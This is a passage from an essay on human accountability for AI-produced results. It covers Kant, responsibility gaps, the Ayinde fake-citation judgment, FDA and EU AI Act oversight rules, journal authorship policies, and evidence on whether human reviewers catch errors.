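There will probably be too many verified findings for people to explain them all. Heidari and Mohseni would start with those whose failure would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that affect people's control over the goals and uses of research. Their criteria leave out how likely a finding is to fail, which also matters. Hundreds of theorems depend on the Riemann hypothesis, but there is almost no chance that it is false. A drug that a million people take without anyone knowing how it works may deserve attention sooner, even if no other research depends on it.

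Heidari and Mohseni also allow an exception for urgent needs. Doctors don't need it to prescribe an unexplained treatment that has passed clinical trials, because the ordinary rules already permit that. It is for cases where the research itself should skip the work of understanding, for instance by leaving both the experiments and their interpretation to AI because a faster result would save many lives. They set four conditions:

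1. The stakes are exceptional.
2. The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide on the exception democratically.
3. The researchers disclose it.
4. The results get priority when people later work on explaining them.

Accountable people would still have to decide what the research is for. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because a democratic decision takes time and the exception is for situations where time is short. Legislators could decide in advance who may declare such an emergency and when the declaration expires. They would need to set the expiry date carefully, since there will always be a case for continuing a research programme that works well without human understanding.

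### Who would enforce the rules?

Heidari and Mohseni rely mainly on institutions that control something researchers want. Journals could refuse papers without labels, and funders could pay people to explain AI-found results. Software can check that a label is present but not that it is accurate. Reviewers can test a claim of understanding by asking the authors to explain the result without AI. But reviewers are already scarce, and authors have an obvious reason to overstate their understanding.

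Companies are harder to influence because they can publish results on their own websites without a journal or a grant. Heidari and Mohseni admit that the scientific community's norms don't bind AI companies in the same way, and that following their recommendations would not be enough. They still offer their principle as a standard for judging companies. By that standard, a company does well if it releases proofs people can check and pays for the work of explaining them, and badly if it releases results faster than anyone can examine them.

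Medicine has much stronger enforcement than mathematics or ordinary software. A company generally can't sell a new drug without a regulator's approval, and the regulator could require it to disclose that nobody knows how the drug works and to keep monitoring patients. Mathematics has nothing comparable, but an unexplained theorem rarely hurts anyone. Ordinary software is more worrying, because a company can usually deploy a program nobody understands without asking anyone's permission, and its customers may have no way to find out.

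## Why does the duty to understand stay with people?

If a program that nobody understands wrongly stops someone's benefits, they will want to know who is responsible. The usual answer is that a person is, however much of the work a machine did, and that this person therefore has to understand what they relied on. People repeat this so often that they rarely spell out the argument for it, which goes roughly like this:

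1. When people act on a model's output and this affects others, someone has to answer for it.
2. Answering for something means giving reasons, accepting correction and bearing the consequences.
3. Present AI systems can't do all of this.
4. So a person has to.
5. Nobody can answer for something they don't understand at all.
6. So a person has to understand at least something about it.

The conclusion is modest, because the "something" a person must understand could be the output, the tool that produced it or only the grounds for relying on it. Much of the disagreement about the duty is over which of these it requires.

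### Does a person have to answer?

An AI program runs because somebody decided to run it, so its mistakes are unlike a lightning strike, which nobody has to answer for. A society could still choose to hold nobody responsible for those mistakes and pay the people harmed from a fund, much as New Zealand's accident compensation scheme pays for injured people's treatment regardless of fault. But if a program stopped someone's benefits, the payment wouldn't explain why or prevent the program from doing the same to someone else.

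The three parts of answering for something don't always occur together. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes answerability, an obligation to explain and justify what you did, from being a fitting target of blame. On this view, people ask for reasons first, and blame becomes appropriate only if someone can neither justify nor excuse their conduct. A user who checked a model carefully and still got a wrong answer may be able to give good reasons for relying on it.

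Language models can already do some of what the second step requires. They give reasons when asked, although these may not be what produced the answer, and they often change an answer when a user points out a mistake. Bearing consequences is harder because, as Heidari and Mohseni point out, models have no reputation to lose and nobody can sanction them as they would a colleague. A company can retrain or withdraw a model after a serious mistake, but this is more like repairing a faulty lift than punishing someone. The people harmed can still hold only the company to account.

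This could change, and so could the conclusion. Heidari and Mohseni would still leave some decisions to people, and they compare these decisions to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. That is a good reason for people to decide what a society should pursue, but it has little bearing on whether a proof is correct, which doesn't depend on a vote.

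The fourth step also leaves open which person has to answer. It could be the user, their employer, the developer or even a company, which the law treats as a person for many purposes. Courts can make a company pay, and its staff can explain what it did.

The fifth step is only partly true. Employers often have to pay for damage their employees cause at work, and a government minister may resign over a mistake in an office they have never visited. Neither has to understand what went wrong to bear the consequences. But a minister who knows nothing about the office can't explain the mistake or judge whether a new procedure would prevent it, and has to bring someone who can. So people can sign a document or pay compensation without any understanding, but they need some to give reasons and accept correction sensibly.

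### Kant's complaint

In a 1784 essay on enlightenment, Immanuel Kant complained about how comfortable it is to let others think for you. He wrote that he wouldn't need to make any effort himself if he had a book to understand for him, a pastor to be his conscience and a doctor to choose his diet. A language model makes this much easier than a book does, because it answers questions about the reader's own case. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) applies Kant's motto, "Have the courage to use your own understanding!", to machine-made proofs.

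Kant blamed only people who were able to use their own understanding but lacked the resolve or courage to do it without guidance. His criticism doesn't apply to someone who still can't follow the Riemann proof after a year of honest work, because that person isn't being lazy or timid.

Gamburd distinguishes proofs that people have not read from proofs that nobody could take in within a lifetime. OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was the first kind when Gamburd wrote about it. No human was publicly known to have read all of it, but people presumably could. Gamburd expects machines to produce the second kind before long. Kant could reasonably have criticized mathematicians for leaving the first kind unread, but not the second.

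Gamburd also worries about a loss that is nobody's fault. The philosopher John Locke recommended mathematics because it made people reasonable. In Gamburd's account, a reasonable person would follow the proof of Pythagoras's theorem back until they saw why the theorem had to be true, rather than accept it on Euclid's word. For Enlightenment thinkers, mathematics showed that people could have knowledge without relying on authority. If nobody can follow the most important proofs, mathematics is a much worse example of this, even if every mathematician has worked as hard as anyone could ask.

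### Can there be a duty to do the impossible?

The most serious objection to the argument is that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. If no one can understand a proof or program, no one can be obliged to understand it, and a rule requiring them to would just encourage people to pretend.

One reply is that the duty then applies to the grounds for reliance and to the decision to rely. Suppose a model designs a footbridge with an odd lattice of struts, and the engineer who has to approve it can't work out why. The engineer can still check the stresses with separate software, find out what happens if a strut fails, and ask which loads people have tested the design under. If the answers aren't good enough, the engineer can refuse, so they can always meet a duty to approve the bridge only if they understand enough. The objection shows that nobody has to understand why the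 model chose the lattice, but it doesn't show that anyone may build the bridge without understanding enough to approve it. Urgent cases are harder, because refusing can also lead to deaths.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, reach a similar conclusion, mainly about soldiers. They think people with good judgement and a minimal knowledge of what a system does can use it responsibly, even if they don't understand it and perhaps couldn't. In one of their examples, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the video, sees no weapon and overrules the system.

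The human in this example needs the video, enough time to watch it and the authority to overrule the system, but doesn't need to know how the system classifies objects. Wood and Rebera warn that people who supervise machines often lack these things. In high-frequency trading, for instance, nobody can react fast enough to step in. Wood and Rebera also put a lot of weight on intuitions that nobody could write down as rules, and they infer that machines can't have them. That inference has the same weakness as Naur's argument that only people can have a program's theory.

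Good grounds for relying on a model are not always enough, though. Suppose a benefits office uses a model that is right about 97% of claims. An official who refuses a claim can truthfully say that the model has a good record, but the claimant wants to know whether their claim is among the 3% it gets wrong. They need a reason specific to their case, such as having savings over the limit, so that they can challenge it if it is wrong. A mathematician who uses the Riemann hypothesis doesn't owe anyone such an explanation, so good grounds for believing it are enough.

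The reply could also make the duty too easy, if people could meet it by saying that everyone else trusts the system. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that how much people need to understand depends on their responsibility, and that ignorance doesn't necessarily excuse an organisation that had an obligation to learn. The engineer could reasonably say that the lattice was beyond them, but not that the load tests were, because they could have asked about those.

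### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. People are normally responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it. A machine that learns from experience may do something that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame either of them, and he called this a responsibility gap.

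Dog owners can't predict everything their dogs will do, but they know that dogs sometimes bite, and we expect them to take precautions near children. Similarly, a company that deploys an unpredictable system knows that it may behave in unexpected ways, and has to explain why it thought the risk was acceptable. So we can usually expect the company to give reasons and pay compensation, even if it didn't foresee the specific harm. It isn't always to blame, though, just as a dog owner who took every sensible precaution may have been unlucky. We might still make that owner pay without thinking they did anything wrong.

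The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite problem in 2019. When a complicated automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. Elish called this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In this case the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

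One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system signalled a valve to close. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. They misunderstood the plant partly because of how other people had designed the panel.

Naming a responsible person is therefore not enough. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, that person also needs access to the evidence, the authority to decide and a chance to respond. They need time as well. An office clerk who has to approve 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even with no breaks. If one of those decisions is wrong, the manager who set the target is at least as responsible as the clerk.

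### What the law asks people to understand

The leading English judgment on lawyers' use of AI is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A barrister in a claim against the council over temporary housing had cited five cases that didn't exist, one of them with the reference number of a real but unrelated case. The barrister denied using AI tools for legal research, and the court didn't determine where the citations came from. But it used this case and another to set out what lawyers who use AI have to do.

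Lawyers who use AI for research have a "professional duty" to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before using them in their work. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible when they rely on a trainee's work.

Anyone can look up whether a case exists without understanding any law. But the barrister had also written that the council was required to house the claimant during a review, when the word in the statute is only "may". To catch that mistake, a lawyer has to read the statute and understand the argument. Barristers' professional rules already give them reason to do this, by forbidding them to put forward a contention they don't consider properly arguable.

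The case also nearly produced something like a moral crumple zone. When the council complained, a paralegal at the law centre that had hired the barrister sent a reply that treated the fake citations as "cosmetic errors". The paralegal appeared to have written it. Internal emails later showed that the barrister had drafted it and the paralegal's supervisor had approved it, asking only for "me" and "I" to become "we". The High Court found that the paralegal was not at fault in any way. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

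In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, recommended keeping responsibility with lawyers. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the council's 15 recommendations, which are not yet rules, would not generally require lawyers to declare that they used AI for written arguments. Lawyers' existing duties make them responsible for accuracy.

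Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) describes a proposed stricter rule for witnesses, who would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. This makes sense because a lawyer can check a model's legal research and adopt it, but the court wants a witness's own memory in their own words. A witness who signed a model's version of events would not be providing that, even if every sentence were true.

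How strictly American law regulates software that advises clinicians depends partly on whether they can understand its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some of this software doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. The FDA revised its guidance on such software in January 2026, but only Congress can change the condition.

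If doctors can't follow a piece of software, a company can still apply to sell it as a medical device, which may mean giving the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. So the law accepts testing where explanation isn't possible, much as London recommended for opaque medical AI.

The EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on understanding the tool. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it for systems like these until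 as late as December 2027.

An overseer could meet all these conditions and still be unable to tell a rejected applicant why the system ranked them low. Article 86 of the Act partly covers this by giving people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions.

### What authors have to understand

Scientific journals began to bar AI systems from authorship in early 2023, after researchers listed ChatGPT as an author of several papers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, explains that chatbots "cannot be responsible" for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Human authors have to agree to be accountable for all of it.

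Authors don't all have to understand the whole paper, but the committee asks them to be able to identify which co-authors are responsible for which other parts. In a paper with 99 authors, a reader with a question about a detector can find the person who knows about it. If a model did that part of the work, there may be no such person. One of the authors has to take responsibility for that part, and if they can't explain it, they are accountable for it mostly in name.

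The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), signed by more than 2,600 people and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, takes a similar position. Under the declaration, when mathematicians use automated techniques, responsibility for correctness and for citing earlier work remains "exclusively with the human authors". The declaration values understanding, but its rule on correctness doesn't require authors to have it. It only suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools find. An author could take responsibility for correctness by checking a proof in Lean without being able to explain how the proof worked.

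The declaration also cannot make anyone comply. De Toffoli and Duede write that many people think AI companies have ignored parts of it, including the parts on open science and human authorship.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) proposes a rule of thumb that a result should not be published unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that credits the right people. If no human can properly explain a proof, Tao thinks mathematicians should regard it as incomplete, "even if it has been formally verified".

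Tao tries to say what mathematicians want from solving problems beyond correct proofs. Clear writing helps, but he warns that AI can polish a proof so much that the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy. In human writing, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where to slow down. Even after a good write-up, other mathematicians have to digest the result.

Alpöge's proof would have failed Tao's test in November, because Alpöge said he hadn't mastered large parts of it. If "published" includes posting code online, the rule would have done real harm, because people such as Sernau and Rubinstein couldn't start explaining the proof until they had it. The rule is much more reasonable for journals, where publication normally marks finished work. Authors could still post a verified proof and say which parts they don't understand, as Alpöge did.

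On this reading, the objection about impossible duties also fails, because someone who can't understand a proof can follow the rule by not submitting it to a journal.

Some leading mathematicians already hold themselves to similar standards. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Martin Hairer recommends tracing sources and rewriting material in your own words, and Jacob Tsimerman uses AI to speed up routine work but checks its outputs independently. Rewriting a text takes longer than signing it as is, but it can show authors which parts they don't understand.

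The rules differ most in what they expect the responsible person to understand.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What the responsible person has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| *Ayinde* | In force for lawyers in England and Wales | The output, well enough to check it against the law |
| US condition on clinical software | In force | The basis of each recommendation; otherwise the software may count as a medical device |
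| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Original date August 2026; Commission proposed a delay | The tool's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output |
| Journal rules on AI authors | In force at journals that have adopted them | Not specified; human authors must be accountable for the work |
| *Leiden Declaration* | Voluntary | Not specified; human authors are responsible for correctness |
| Tao's rule | One mathematician's proposal | The result, well enough to give an expert talk on it |

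Tao's rule is the strictest in the table, although a mistake in pure mathematics rarely hurts anyone. The strictness makes some sense because mathematicians, unlike most patients, often want the explanation itself.

### Does human sign-off catch errors?

Most of these rules assume that the responsible person will notice when something is wrong. In *Ayinde*, the law centre didn't routinely check the citations it received from barristers. It hadn't occurred to the staff involved that a barrister would rely on cases that didn't exist.

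The problem continued after the judgment. By 28 October 2026 the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases in the UK. In September, Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*, reported a ban on a lawyer who had repeatedly failed to verify AI-assisted submissions. But we can't tell from these cases how often sign-off fails, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers have prepared with AI or how many false citations they removed before filing.

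In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists graded about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy was about 80% with right suggestions and about 20% with wrong ones. All of them could see the scan and had the authority to disagree. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in a clinic.

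People also miss errors when no AI is involved. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of several papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The reviewers found about three of the nine on average. Language models can make this worse. Wen and colleagues found that training them on human approval can make their mistakes more convincing.

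Ben Green, who studies how governments use technology, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. He also warned that the policies can make a faulty system seem acceptable to use, because a human is supposedly there to catch its mistakes.

Human review can make results worse. Suppose a model makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer corrects half of them but wrongly overturns 1% of the 990 correct decisions. This removes 5 mistakes and adds about 10, leaving about 15. If the model had made 100 mistakes, the same reviewer would have removed 50 and added 9, leaving 59. This reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only if the model is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

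A reviewer who was useful last year may do more harm than good once the model has improved. This assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If the reviewer is especially good at catching the few that could kill someone, it may be worth keeping the reviewer and accepting more small mistakes.

Heidari and Mohseni suggest that researchers interpret their results themselves before asking an AI. This should make their judgement more independent, but independence may not be enough. In a small study of radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who recorded their own answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. People also need a way to tell which of their disagreements with the AI are justified, such as the video in Wood and Rebera's example or the law reports in *Ayinde*.

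Organisations can plant errors to test whether their reviewers catch them. Airport security does this by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screeners notice. A benefits office could add 50 decisions it knows are wrong to a month's work and remove them before they affect anyone. If its reviewers caught 45, the office would have some reason to rely on their signatures, but if they caught 15, it would need to give them more time, better evidence or fewer decisions to review.
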